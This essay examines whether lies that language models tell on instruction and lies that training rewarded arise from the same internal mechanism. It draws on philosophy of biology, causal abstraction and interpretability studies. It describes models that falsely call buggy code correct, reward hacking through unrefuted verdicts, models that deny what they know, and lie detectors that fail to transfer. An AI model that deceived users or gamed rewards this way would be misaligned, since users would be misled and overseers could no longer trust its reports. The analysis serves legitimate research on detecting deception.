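# Causal history and causal role in deciding whether two deception mechanisms in neural networks are the same

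## Instructed lies, rewarded lies and the question of one mechanism

Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, sometimes mislead their users. Researchers who study the models' inner workings want to find the parts responsible. When they find such parts in two places, they have to decide whether these are one mechanism or two. Biologists have long had the same problem with organs and behaviours, and philosophers of biology have proposed several incompatible ways to settle it. Some classify parts by what they do now, others by how they came to be there. The choice matters for language models because a model can come to deceive by quite different routes.

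Suppose a short Python function should return the nth term of an arithmetic progression, a + (n − 1)d, but uses n − 2 instead of n − 1. With a first term of 1 and a step of 2, it returns 7 as the fifth term instead of 9. A user asks a model whether the function is correct, and the model says it is.

Suppose this happens twice. In the first case, the system prompt, the standing text that an operator places before the user's message, tells the model to deceive the user about bugs. In the second, no one has told the model to deceive, but its training rewarded the verdict "correct" whenever no test could refute it. Because tests can reveal bugs but can't prove that a program is correct, such training rewards a false verdict on every buggy program whose bug the tests miss. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) used this function as an example in their experiments on such rewards in *Honesty Is a Race*.

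Suppose someone examines both models and finds the same parts doing the same work. In each, one part detects the error in the formula, another keeps that information from affecting the answer, and the model gives its confident verdict. Real models may not match this closely, and only experiments can show whether they do. But even if they matched perfectly, two people could agree about everything now happening inside both networks and still disagree about whether this is one mechanism or two.

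### What training changes and what a prompt changes

A neural network passes information through layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. Training adjusts these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as starting with pretraining, in which the model processes a very large amount of text and other data, usually to learn to predict the next token (a word or part of one). Fine-tuning then trains the model further on something narrower. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and a scoring rule, called the reward, gives positive feedback for some and negative feedback for others. Here, "base model" means the model at the start of a given round of further training, regardless of any earlier rounds.

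The step from reward to habit is quite mechanical. In the procedure that Bottman and Oblomkov use, the model writes eight answers to the same question, the reward function scores each one, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. It then shifts the weights to make above-average answers more probable and below-average answers less probable. Say five of the eight answers call the buggy function correct and are rewarded. The other three report a bug, support the claim with a counterexample that doesn't work, and get no reward. The update makes "correct" a more likely answer next time, and it has no term for the user or for what the user will come to believe.

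A network's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, while its activations are the numbers its units take on as it processes a particular input. The activations at a given layer and token can be treated as a point $x$ in a space of thousands of dimensions. A fair amount of evidence suggests that networks encode many concepts, at least roughly, as directions in this space. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) review that evidence in *From Weights to Activations* and claim only that the approximate structure is stable enough for researchers to intervene on it. One can get a candidate direction for deception by subtracting the average activations over many honest responses from the average over many misleading ones.

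A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from the activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations $x$, $w \cdot x + c$, and classifies a sum above zero as, say, "deceptive". In steering, researchers add a multiple of a direction $v$ to the activations while the model is writing, so that $x$ becomes $x + \alpha v$, and check whether the model's behaviour changes. A probe can succeed where steering fails, because a network may contain information that it does not use. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, urge caution in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network, and this caution applies strongly to deception. A probe that picks out the buggy programs shows that the model registers the bug, but not what produces the false verdict.

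### Instruction, incentive and reward

The literature on deceptive models often sorts cases into "instructed" and everything else. Everything else contains at least two things that need separate names.

*Instructed deception* is a misleading output that the model produces because the prompt tells it to deceive. *Incentive-prompted deception* is a misleading output that the model produces because the prompt describes a situation in which deceiving is advantageous, without telling it to deceive. In the running case, the system prompt might mention only that the client will cancel the contract if one more bug turns up today. *Reward-trained deception* is a misleading output that became frequent because training rewarded it.

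Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compares deception under instruction with deception under incentive. Every system prompt in the study contains a scenario and a true fact, and the user then asks about that fact. One set of prompts adds an order to be honest or to deceive, and the other adds only an incentive. Luikham calls deception under the incentive "spontaneous", and motivates the study by noting that deployed models deceive without being instructed to. That seems right, but a deployed model might do so because of its situation or because of what its training rewarded, and "spontaneous" covers both. Luikham's experiment varies only the prompt, using the same network, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with the same weights in both conditions.

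An incentive in the prompt therefore differs from a reward in training. The client's threat is a sentence that the model reads. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, explains that a model's weights are fixed while it is in use and the prompt serves as working memory, whereas instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Deleting the sentence about the client removes the incentive from the next conversation, but a model trained with rewards for unrefuted verdicts keeps calling buggy programs correct after the rewards stop, until something changes its weights again.

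Instructed deception also depends on training. A model obeys a system prompt because earlier fine-tuning made it obedient, and it probably learned to conceal things from pretraining text in which people do so. In the running case, training favoured following instructions in one model and the misleading verdict itself in the other. Anyone who wants to count mechanisms by their origins has to say which part of the training history matters.

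*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) draws a different distinction, based on what the developers intended. It contrasts misleading behaviour that developers induce on purpose, through the prompt, the fine-tuning data or a reward designed to be gamed, with misleading behaviour that emerges from ordinary training. The paper's programming experiment closely resembles the running case. Human evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the experiment rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. After training, the evaluators accepted wrong programs more often (their false positive rate rose by 18.3 percentage points), while correctness barely changed. But a developer's intention leaves no separate trace in the network. If a reward designed to be gamed and one designed in good faith reinforce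 the same outputs, they change the weights in the same way, and both produce reward-trained deception in the sense used here.

Lies can also originate in imitation training, which is easy to mistake for reward. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built models with known hidden behaviours to test lie detectors. They wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour, collected the model's responses under that prompt, had a second model tidy them up, removed the prompt, and fine-tuned the original model to imitate the result. One of these models concludes in its private reasoning that the user is a woman, uses feminine endings when it translates the user's sentence into French, and then denies having any information about the user's gender. Its prompt contains no instruction when it does this, and this round of training involved no reward. It learned the behaviour by imitating responses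 that an earlier instruction had produced. Results from models like these are relevant to lies instilled by training, but they can't substitute for results about reward.

### A mechanism for what?

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that interpretability researchers use the word "mechanism", or should use it, in roughly the same sense as philosophers of science. A mechanism in this sense consists of parts and activities organised so that together they produce a phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) adds that "All mechanisms are mechanisms of some phenomenon". The phenomenon determines what the mechanism includes, because a part belongs only if it is relevant to producing that phenomenon.

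In the buggy function example, the mechanism's boundary depends on which phenomenon we are explaining. If the phenomenon is that the model calls a wrong program correct although it has registered the error, the two models might well share a mechanism. The part that processes "deceive the user" then looks like an input to the mechanism rather than a part of it. But if the phenomenon is that the model carries out a deceptive instruction, the part that processes the instruction is inside the mechanism, and the reward-trained model has nothing that corresponds to it. The claim that the parts play the same role therefore assumes a boundary, and moving that boundary can often produce a match or a mismatch.

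"Work" is also ambiguous, because philosophers use the word "function" in two senses. In the causal-role sense, which goes back to Robert Cummins in 1975, a part's function is what it now contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. Pumping is a function of the heart in this sense because it contributes to the body's capacity to circulate blood. In the selected-effect sense, a part's function is the past effect that explains, through a process of selection, why the part is there now. Pumping is a function in this sense too, since animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood. The sound a heart makes is not, because hearts were not selected for their sound. The sound can still have a causal-role function if we choose a suitable system, such as a clinic where a doctor uses a stethoscope to listen for a faulty valve.

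By stipulation, the component that keeps the error away from the answer makes the same contribution in both models, so its causal-role function is the same. Its selected-effect function may differ. In the reward-trained model, the component may exist, or be as strong as it is, because unrefuted verdicts were rewarded. In the instructed model, it may be a leftover from pretraining that the system prompt happens to activate.

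### What hangs on the answer

Much of the research on deceptive models studies lies that the models were instructed to tell, largely because these are easier to produce. To test prompted lying, Cooney and colleagues took trivia questions that a model could answer and attached one of 64 prompts that induce lying or one of 64 that induce honesty, which gave them about 5,000 labelled samples. Each of their trained models needed some 2,000 purpose-written questions, a round of editing, a round of fine-tuning, and checks that the model held the belief it was denying. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), researchers also instruct models how to answer true-or-false questions, then fit a linear probe at every layer to the activations just before the answer. Misleading behaviour that nobody asked for is the greater worry, and the hope, as Wen and colleagues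 observe of earlier work, is that the conclusions will carry over to it.

Whether detectors carry over from instructed lies to rewarded ones depends on what the two have in common inside the model. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that a detector can be expected to work beyond its training examples only if consistent mechanisms, at some level, underlie the cases. They consider it an open empirical question whether such mechanisms exist. They also doubt that a model playing a deceiver on request intends to deceive, but that is a question about what deception is. Wen and colleagues found that a probing method that was nearly perfect at catching a model fine-tuned to write flawed code on a secret trigger did no better than chance on their reward-trained models. This shows that nobody should assume detectors will transfer,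 but it doesn't show that the mechanisms differ. The reward-trained models were small and may have represented their wrong answers as right, in which case there was no concealed knowledge for a probe to find.

Lumping mechanisms together can also lead to the opposite mistake. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits: one hides dangerous capabilities from regulators, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and a third withholds a diagnosis from a user with chest pain and sends them to emergency care. Standard methods might flag all three as the same "deceptive" mechanism because each conceals something the model has stored. A developer who removed them all on that basis would lose two circuits worth keeping.

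There are four main positions on how to count the mechanisms. On the causal-role view, the two models have the same mechanism if their parts make the same contributions to the same capacity, regardless of how the parts arose. On the selection view there are two mechanisms, since training kept the parts in one model because misleading verdicts earned reward, and kept the parts in the other for a different reason. On the descent view, the mechanism is the same if both models inherited the parts from a common base model, even if those parts have since come to serve different uses. On the fourth view, the question has no answer until someone specifies the purpose of the classification, so an engineer building a lie detector and an engineer repairing a reward function could count differently and both be right.

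## The view that mechanisms are the same when their parts do the same work

Cummins (1975) set out the causal-role sense of "function" in *Functional Analysis*. He thought that when nobody designed a thing, stating the function of one of its parts doesn't explain why the part is there, though most philosophers at the time assumed it did. For example, the heart's pumping explains how blood gets around the body, but not how the animal came to have a heart.

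His alternative begins with a capacity of a whole system. The investigator breaks it down into simpler capacities of the parts, which add up to the capacity of the whole when exercised in the right order. An assembly line, for example, can make a product because its stations each do one task, in sequence. A worker can do many things, but their function on the line is the task that explains how the line makes its product. If the line makes two products, the same worker may have a different function for each.

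In Cummins's definition, a part $x$ functions as a $\phi$ in a system $s$, relative to an analysis $A$ of the system's capacity to $\psi$, if and only if $x$ can $\phi$ in $s$ and $A$ adequately explains the capacity to $\psi$ partly by citing $x$'s capacity to $\phi$. For the heart, $\phi$ is pumping and $\psi$ is transporting food, oxygen and waste. The definition does not refer to the past. Cummins says that if flying stopped helping pigeons to survive, enabling flight would still be a function of their wings.

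By the 1990s most philosophers of biology preferred the selected-effect sense of "function", at least for evolutionary biology. In *Function Without Purpose* (1994), the philosopher Amundson and the biologist Lauder replied that anatomists who study evolution use Cummins's sense every day. Suppose an anatomist wants to know how a fish's jaw crushes things. One muscle's function in the jaw is to pull a bone, at the right moment in the cycle, into a position where the bone can support part of a rolling, grinding motion. The anatomist may have chosen this jaw because the fish eats snails, but the analysis uses neither the fish's diet nor past selection.

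Selected effects are also hard to establish. Amundson and Lauder cite experiments with model insects in which short wings gave no aerodynamic benefit but helped to raise body temperature, so wings may first have spread because they kept insects warm. Anatomists would make little progress if they had to settle such questions before describing a wing muscle. Comparing mechanisms by what their parts do avoids this problem, but the advantage is smaller for neural networks, since a developer can record every reward and save copies of the weights during training.

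### From flow charts to swapped activations

Cummins required that one could, in principle, draw the organisation of the parts as a flow chart. Interpretability researchers can test whether such a chart is true of a network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the general theory. It compares two causal models, each a set of variables with rules for computing some from others. The low-level model $L$ is the network, with its thousands of activations. The high-level model $H$ is a small graph whose variables a person can understand.

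An alignment between the two assigns each variable in $H$ its own group of low-level variables and a map that translates the group's values into values of the high-level variable. Activations that correspond to nothing in $H$ are left unassigned. Single neurons often help represent several concepts, so researchers usually rotate the activation space first and assign directions in it rather than neurons.

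The graph is a correct abstraction if intervening and translating give the same result in either order:

$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L^{I})) = \mathrm{Solve}(H^{\omega(I)})$$

Here $L^{I}$ is the network after an intervention $I$, "Solve" gives the resulting values of all the variables, $\tau$ translates network states into states of the graph, and $\omega$ translates interventions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation alone doesn't locate each high-level variable in the network. A claim that certain parts do the same work therefore also needs an alignment that locates those variables.

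In practice, most of the interventions are swaps. A researcher runs the network on a base input and on a source input, copies the activations assigned to one variable from the source run into the base run, and checks whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the output matches the prediction.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which the input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The graph computes whether the first pair matches, whether the second does, and whether those two results agree. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 combinations of base and source for swapping one intermediate result and 531,441 for swapping both. A small network they built by hand to follow the graph passes every test.

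Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that a system implements a computation only if the computation is a causal abstraction of the system, possibly after a change of coordinates. They also want a notion of implementation that doesn't depend on how the system learned. The causal-role view can therefore count two networks as having the same mechanism for a behaviour if one graph is a correct abstraction of both, each under its own alignment.

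### A toy graph for false reports

Take a model that someone asks whether a program is correct, and suppose that four variables describe what happens inside. $T$ is what the model represents as true: 1 if it represents the program as correct and 0 if it represents it as buggy. $C$ is a cue that calls for a false report. $G$ is a gate, which is on when the cue is present. $O$ is the output, where 1 means "correct" and 0 means "buggy". The model reports $T$ when the gate is off and its negation when the gate is on:

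$$G = C, \qquad O = \begin{cases} T & \text{if } G = 0 \\ 1 - T & \text{if } G = 1 \end{cases}$$

For the faulty arithmetic-progression function, $T$ is 0. The model reports the bug when the cue is absent, but when the cue is present, the gate reverses the report and the model answers "correct".

In the instructed model, $C$ is the order in the system prompt, and in the reward-trained model it is "nobody can check this claim". The graphs are identical from $G$ onward, so the same swaps there have the same effects. They differ upstream of $G$, so deleting the order turns the gate off only in the instructed model, and giving the user a test that exposes the bug turns it off only in the reward-trained model.

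Whether this is one mechanism or two depends, as before, on what we want to explain. The two models share a mechanism that starts at $G$ and $T$, but not one that includes whatever computes $C$. The causal-role view alone doesn't determine which parts belong to the mechanism, and defenders of the purpose-relative view will count that in their favour.

If a single network responds to both cues, researchers can run a more direct test. They can start with a run that has neither cue, in which the gate is off, and copy in the gate's activations from a run with the instruction and, separately, from a run on an uncheckable claim. If the two cues work through one gate, each copy should reverse the report, and both sets of activations should come from the same place in the network.

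Training might instead have changed how the model computes truth, without building a gate. Suppose the model computes a truth score for "this program is correct" and sets $T$ to 1 whenever the score is positive. The bug brings the score to −2, but training has taught the network to add 3 on claims that nobody can check. The score becomes +1, $T$ becomes 1, and the output follows $T$. The user gets the same wrong answer, but $T$ no longer registers the error, and nothing downstream hides it. The small reward-trained models of Wen and colleagues may have worked this way.

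In the running example, a gate that reverses reports would make the model call sound programs buggy whenever the cue was on. An order to deceive might require that, but a reward for unrefuted "correct" verdicts doesn't, because it reinforces "correct" on sound and buggy programs alike. Such a reward would more plausibly produce a gate that forces the answer "correct" whatever $T$ is.

All three designs call the buggy function correct when the cue is present, but two swaps can tell them apart. Both use the run on the buggy function with the cue as the base and replace its value of $T$ with one from a run without the cue, first on a sound program ($T = 1$) and then on a buggy one ($T = 0$).

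| Design | No swap | $T$ set to 1 | $T$ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate reverses the report | "correct" | "buggy" | "correct" |
| Gate forces "correct" | "correct" | "correct" | "correct" |
| Training shifts the truth score | "correct" | "correct" | "buggy" |

On the causal-role view, there are three mechanisms here, although a user who submits only buggy programs sees the same behaviour from all of them. Similar outputs are therefore far from enough to make two mechanisms the same, and experiments are needed to determine whether real instructed and uninstructed deception meet the view's standard.

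### Why history seems to drop out

The best argument for ignoring history concerns what can cause an output. Write $\theta$ for a model's weights, $x$ for the whole input including the system prompt, $h$ for the training history and $o$ for the output. With the network's design and the method of sampling words held fixed,

$$P(o \mid \theta, x, h) = P(o \mid \theta, x).$$

A network's weights and input determine the probabilities of all its possible answers, whether the weights came from reward, from imitation or from a copied file. Philosophers say in such cases that the present structure "screens off" the history, meaning that the history adds nothing to a prediction of the answer once the weights and input are given. Geiger, Ibeling and their co-authors observe that we can already account for everything a network does from its weights, activation functions and vectors of activations. However,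 nobody can understand an account at that level.

Even Neander, a leading defender of selected functions, grants in *Functional analysis and the species design* (2017) that these functions lack the relevant causal efficacy, though she argues that physiologists need them to explain how complex systems operate. If we study mechanisms to predict or prevent a model's lies, it seems we should classify the mechanisms by what can make a difference to those lies.

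The equation is correct, but it shows only that history is irrelevant once we know all of the weights, $\theta$. A causal graph omits nearly all of that detail. Two models can share the graph from $G$ onward and still have very different weights, so they might behave differently on untested inputs, and their histories might help to predict which ones. For history to be irrelevant once we know only the *roles*, the equation would also have to hold with the graph in place of $\theta$. That is an empirical claim, and nothing about how networks compute guarantees it.

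Further training raises a similar issue. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that explaining how a system will adapt generally requires attention to its learning method. This doesn't undermine the first equation, since two copies of the same weights would adapt the same way if given the same further training from a fresh start. But two models that share only a graph may adapt differently.

Cummins himself made the stronger claim that what a natural part does is causally irrelevant to its being there. Single-celled organisms in fresh water have a contractile vacuole, which expels excess water. Some marine species have one too, although their problem is losing water, and Cummins thought its presence almost certainly had the same explanation in both. He argued that an organism has the parts its inherited genetic plan specifies, and that selection "cannot alter a plan, but it can trim the set" of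 plans. McClamrock (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, replies that this misrepresents how evolutionary explanations use functions, and proposes a historical constraint on functional analysis.

Whether or not Cummins is right about vacuoles, his argument applies poorly to neural networks. Reinforcement learning rewrites the weights of the network whose answers were scored, rather than just discarding networks that score poorly, so a part's effects can help explain why that same network still has it, or has a stronger version of it. A defender of the causal-role view does better to rely on screening off, the argument that even if a part's effects shaped the network, only the resulting network acts now.

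### Are roles too cheap?

Critics have long complained that Cummins's definition counts too many things as functions. Under it, clouds have the function of making rain in the water cycle, and the heart has the function of making a throbbing sound, because that helps to explain the noise of the circulatory system. Cummins, who discussed the noise case himself, held that an analysis is more worthwhile to the extent that the parts' capacities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind, and that the parts are organised in a complex way. Explaining a noise by smaller noises does badly on all three criteria. Amundson and Lauder answer the cloud example in the same way, and add that working scientists don't bother with such analyses.

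That answer is fair for clouds, but the problem is much harder for neural networks. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, 2025) prove that if the alignment may use any invertible map, however complex, then under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs it. On a set of buggy programs, all three designs in the table would fit the same network.

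Their experiments show that the problem also arises in practice. The task was to complete a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. With flexible enough maps, they matched a simple algorithm to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and got 100% of the swaps right. With linear maps, the match came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

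The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues object that this restriction has no principled basis, since there is evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that a mapping should help predict what the system does on new kinds of input, which is a better reason to restrict the maps. For example, if a child really compares two pairs of shapes by first judging each pair, the same graph should still predict the child's answers when arrows replace the shapes. A contrived mapping is unlikely to pass that test, because it doesn't follow variables that the system uses.

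I think this standard is right, though demanding. Sutter and colleagues got their perfect scores on held-out examples, so testing an alignment on a few new examples of the same kind is not enough. Someone who finds the reversing gate in both models on short arithmetic functions should test whether the same alignment works on sorting programs, and then on claims unrelated to code. Without those tests, the apparent match between the parts' roles may be due more to the mapping than to the models.

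### Can a coarse description make anything match?

The opposite worry is that a graph can contain too little. Any behaviour fits a graph with two nodes, an input and an output, and *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) confirms that this bare graph counts as a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger, Ibeling and their co-authors reach such a graph in steps. They start from a full causal model of bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours, then drop the comparisons and merge the successive passes until only a map from unsorted lists to sorted ones remains. Every correct sorting method fits that description. Likewise, if we consider only buggy programs and ignore what happens between input and output, the three designs in the table count as the same mechanism.

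One reply is that a two-node graph has no parts between input and output, so it can't show that two models have parts doing the same work. This answers only the extreme case, because there are many levels of detail between two nodes and the full network, and two models can match at one level but not at the next.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) define sameness relative to a chosen level. Two high-level accounts are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this without first working out what the algorithms are, Sun and Toneva make variants of each model by altering components that don't matter to the behaviour. They then check whether a model's internal representations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. If they don't, the two models count as equivalent.

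The measure was tested on 600 networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. There were 100 networks for each of six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count. All the networks were at least 96% accurate. Pairs with the same algorithm scored high on the measure. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. The measure therefore picks up both a fine division into six mechanisms and a coarse one into roughly two.

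A coarse description therefore doesn't make every pair of mechanisms match, provided that people state the level of description before they compare. But "the same mechanism" then means only "the same at this level". For the two deceptive models, a useful level would at least distinguish the reversing gate from the shifted truth score, because an engineer who wants to read the concealed truth from $T$ can do so in only one of the models.

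### What about parts that fail?

A deformed heart that can't pump is still a heart, and it seems natural to say that it is supposed to pump. This doesn't follow from Cummins's definition, under which a part has a function only if it can perform it. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, who both defended the selected-effects view of function, took this as a reason to look to history. On their view, the deformed heart belongs with other hearts because its owner's ancestors survived by having hearts that pumped.

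Amundson and Lauder reply that anatomists can recognise a heart that doesn't work without appealing to natural selection. They go by its connections to other organs, its microscopic structure and how it developed in the embryo. Vertebrate heart muscle has a distinctive tissue structure that a specialist can identify even if the heart never beat. This works as a defence of functional anatomy, but it is awkward for anyone who wants causal roles to settle which parts are the same. Amundson and Lauder defend causal roles as an account of *function*, but they say that these roles don't define the basic categories of anatomy. Anatomists sort parts mainly by homology, or common descent, and only then ask what the parts do.

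The causal-role view allows for some kinds of error. Geiger, Harding and Icard require that an internal state which represents something could also misrepresent it. In the toy graph, $T$ normally tracks whether the program is correct. If a swap sets $T$ to 1 on a buggy program, its value is wrong, and the graph predicts the resulting wrong answer. The view can explain a mistake on one occasion because the part still plays its role on the others.

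A permanent fault is harder for this view to explain. Suppose damage to the weights leaves the gate stuck on, so that the model reverses every report, with or without the cue. A new graph, in which the output is always the negation of $T$, now describes the network in place of the old one, and relative to the new graph every part is doing its work. To call the gate broken, we need a standard other than the network's present workings, such as what a designer wanted or the past effects that led training to keep the gate.

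## The view that a mechanism is defined by what it was selected for

The gate's history can supply a standard for how it should work, which its present workings don't provide. Suppose training kept the gate because it reversed reports when the cue was present and left them unchanged otherwise. A gate that is stuck on then fails to do what explains why the network has it. The philosopher Larry Wright gave this idea its modern form in 1973. In his formula, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there.

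The formula counts too many effects as functions. In a 1976 counterexample by Christopher Boorse, a scientist notices gas escaping from a broken hose, and the gas knocks him out before he can repair it. The break is still there because it releases gas, but nobody would call releasing gas its function.

In the 1980s Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, working independently, replaced Wright's loose "because" with a specific kind of history. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, denies that her account overlaps with Wright's at all. Wright allowed that a part might be there because it is true *now* that such parts have the effect, and she objects that he never explains how a truth about the present could cause anything in the present. The definition in Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), which Buller quotes, is about organisms and their genotypes. A version general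 enough for other things that leave copies has four conditions. An item $X$ has $F$ as its selected-effect function if and only if:

1. $X$ descends, by some kind of copying, from earlier items.
2. Some of those earlier items did $F$, and did it because of features that they passed on.
3. Doing $F$ gave them an advantage over actual rivals that lacked those features.
4. $X$ is there now partly because of that advantage.

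The broken hose fails the first and third conditions because it had no ancestors and no rivals. Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, explains that without the requirement of competition, every stage of any cyclical process would qualify, including rain, which fills the lakes whose evaporation brings more rain. None of the conditions requires $X$ itself to be able to do $F$, and much of the theory's appeal depends on that omission.

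Several critics pointed out that William Harvey discovered what the heart is for without knowing about natural selection, so selection can hardly be what "function" means. Neander still defends the selection theory as an analysis of a concept that biology needs. Millikan thinks the objection misses her account because she offers a theoretical definition, like the statement that water is H₂O, and people used the word "water" for centuries without knowing that. Such a definition is justified if it is useful in building explanations. That is also the fair test of the theory when it is applied to neural networks, where swapping activations can show what a mechanism does now but not what it was selected for.

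### Accident, existence and failure

According to Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, the main case for the selected effects theory is that it explains three things any theory of function should explain. Two of these are the difference between a function and a lucky accident, and why a trait exists. A nose helps its owner breathe and also holds up glasses, but only helping its owner breathe is a function of the nose. When biologists proposed that zebras' stripes deter biting flies, they meant to explain why zebras have stripes. Stripes also entertain people on safari, but that doesn't explain why zebras have them.

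The theory should also let a trait have a function that it can't perform, as the deformed heart does. Millikan argues that we can't explain such cases by saying that *typical* members of the category do the job, because a typical mating display may fail to attract a mate. *Selection is Inescapable*, a recent defence of the theory, cites a harder case from Neander, in which a dysfunction becomes pandemic. If a disease blinded everyone, eyes would still be for seeing. Resemblance to working examples doesn't explain these cases either, since a piece of driftwood shaped just like an oar isn't even a bad oar.

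Millikan also argues that anyone who defines functions by dispositions has to say what "normal conditions" are, because a mouse's disposition to run from cats disappears under water or at 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit. Normal conditions can't be the conditions that mice are in on average. If someone threw all the mice except one into outer space, the last mouse's main disposition "under normal conditions" would be to explode. She thinks normal conditions have to be something like those in which mice's dispositions actually helped them survive, so identifying them requires looking at history.

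The same argument applies to the boundaries of a mechanism, which the causal-role view leaves to the investigator. Millikan observes that a washing machine doesn't determine which inputs belong to its proper operation. People normally filled the washers of the 1920s with a bucket, but they don't fill modern ones that way. For a component shaped by reward, the selection view can identify the proper inputs as those on which the component earned reward. This is an advantage if the training records are available.

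### Direct and derived functions

A theory that requires a history of selection seems to leave new things without functions, and an instructed lie may be new in every detail. Perhaps no model has ever before told anyone that this particular piece of code was correct. Millikan deals with novelty by distinguishing direct from derived proper functions. ("Proper function" is her term for a function that history fixes, and "proper" here means "own", not "correct".)

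Her standard example is the mechanism that rearranges pigment in a chameleon's skin. Its direct function, to match the skin's colour to the background, is relational. When the chameleon sits on brown bark, the mechanism's function is therefore to turn the skin brown. Millikan calls this an *adapted* function because it depends on the present background. The brown skin then has the derived function of hiding the animal from predators, even if no chameleon has ever been quite that shade before.

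Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, sets out the conditions exactly. Let $m$ be the mechanism and $d$ the thing it produces. Then $d$ has $F_2$ as a derived function if and only if:

1. $m$ has both $F_1$ and $F_2$ as proper functions.
2. $m$ performs $F_2$ by first performing $F_1$.
3. $m$ produced $d$ in roughly the way that such mechanisms normally perform $F_1$.

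For the chameleon, $F_1$ is producing a matching skin and $F_2$ is hiding the animal. The word "roughly" allows for faulty products. If the mechanism goes slightly wrong and turns the skin green on brown bark, the green skin still has the function of hiding the chameleon, even though it doesn't perform that function.

Millikan (2021), in *Explanation in Biopsychology*, uses a photocopier to make the point about novelty. A photocopier's job is to match whatever someone puts into the feeder, so its job can be to print a pattern that no copier has ever printed.

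Some philosophers are suspicious of derived functions. Roloff quotes Garson's later complaint that Millikan first denies functions to things that don't reproduce and then gives them functions "of a lesser rank". Roloff replies that a derived function is only a redescription of a direct, relational function together with the circumstances in which it operates. If the pigment mechanism has the function of matching the background, then on brown bark it is supposed to make the skin brown. This seems right, and it means that an instructed lie can have a function in the full sense, which comes from the history of whatever makes the model follow instructions.

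### Two lies with different functions

The rest of this section applies Millikan and Neander's theory to language models, which neither of them was writing about. This assumes that training can create functions as natural selection does. Garson and Millikan both accept that trial-and-error learning can create functions, and Garson also attributes functions to things that a selection process retains without copying.

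In the instructed model, the capacity to follow instructions corresponds to the pigment mechanism.

| | Chameleon | Model told to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Direct function of the mechanism | Match the skin to the background | Do what the prompt asks |
| Present circumstance | Brown bark | An order to deceive the user about bugs |
| Adapted function | Turn the skin brown | Call the buggy program correct |
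| Derived function of the product | Hide the animal | Make the user believe something false |

The last entry for the model is the least secure. A product can inherit only functions that its mechanism has, and fine-tuning may have rewarded answers that looked obedient to a grader, regardless of their effect on anyone's beliefs. In that case, the function of misleading the user comes from the operator, who wrote the prompt for that purpose. Millikan holds that human purposes also have derived functions, as do the activities and artefacts that people produce in accordance with them. The lie's function is therefore derived whether it comes through the model's training or through the operator.

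In the reward-trained model, the false verdict has a direct function because it became frequent by scoring higher than other answers. Its function depends on which of its effects earned the higher score.

Millikan requires that we describe a trait's function by the most general principle that explains the trait's success. In an example she takes from the philosopher Elliott Sober, fruit flies develop thicker skins after many generations under heat stress. The skins keep out heat, but they would keep out cold in the same way, so their function is insulation. In the running case, the verdict "correct" earned reward because no test refuted it, whether the program was sound or buggy. By Millikan's rule, the verdict's function is to go unrefuted and so earn reward, and misleading the user is a by-product that occurs when the program has a bug.

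This changes if people give the rewards and approve wrong answers because the answers convince them. The evaluators' false belief then helps cause the reward. Millikan allows a trait to have a series of functions, each of which helps bring about the next, so misleading people would be a direct function of the verdict, along with earning reward.

Failure also means something different in the two models. Suppose no test refutes the verdict but the user doesn't believe it. The instructed lie has failed, because its function was to mislead the user, but the rewarded lie has succeeded if its function is to go unrefuted. If instead the user believes the verdict but an automatic check the user never sees exposes the bug, the outcomes are reversed. An engineer who compared only the two networks' activations would find no difference in either case.

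To conclude that parts with different functions are different mechanisms, a defender of the selection view must also assume that a part's function determines what kind of part it is. Millikan thinks this holds for many categories, including hearts, thermometers and mating displays. One fish's mating display may look just like another fish's aggression display without being an aggression display. If we classify gates in the same way, the gate in the instructed model and the gate in the reward-trained model are different mechanisms, even if their circuits match connection for connection.

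However, the premise allows a single part to have two functions. A waterfowl's feathers keep it warm and afloat, but they are still one set of feathers. If a single network used one gate both for lies it was instructed to tell in a prompt and for lies that training rewarded, the selection view could count this as one gate with two functions.

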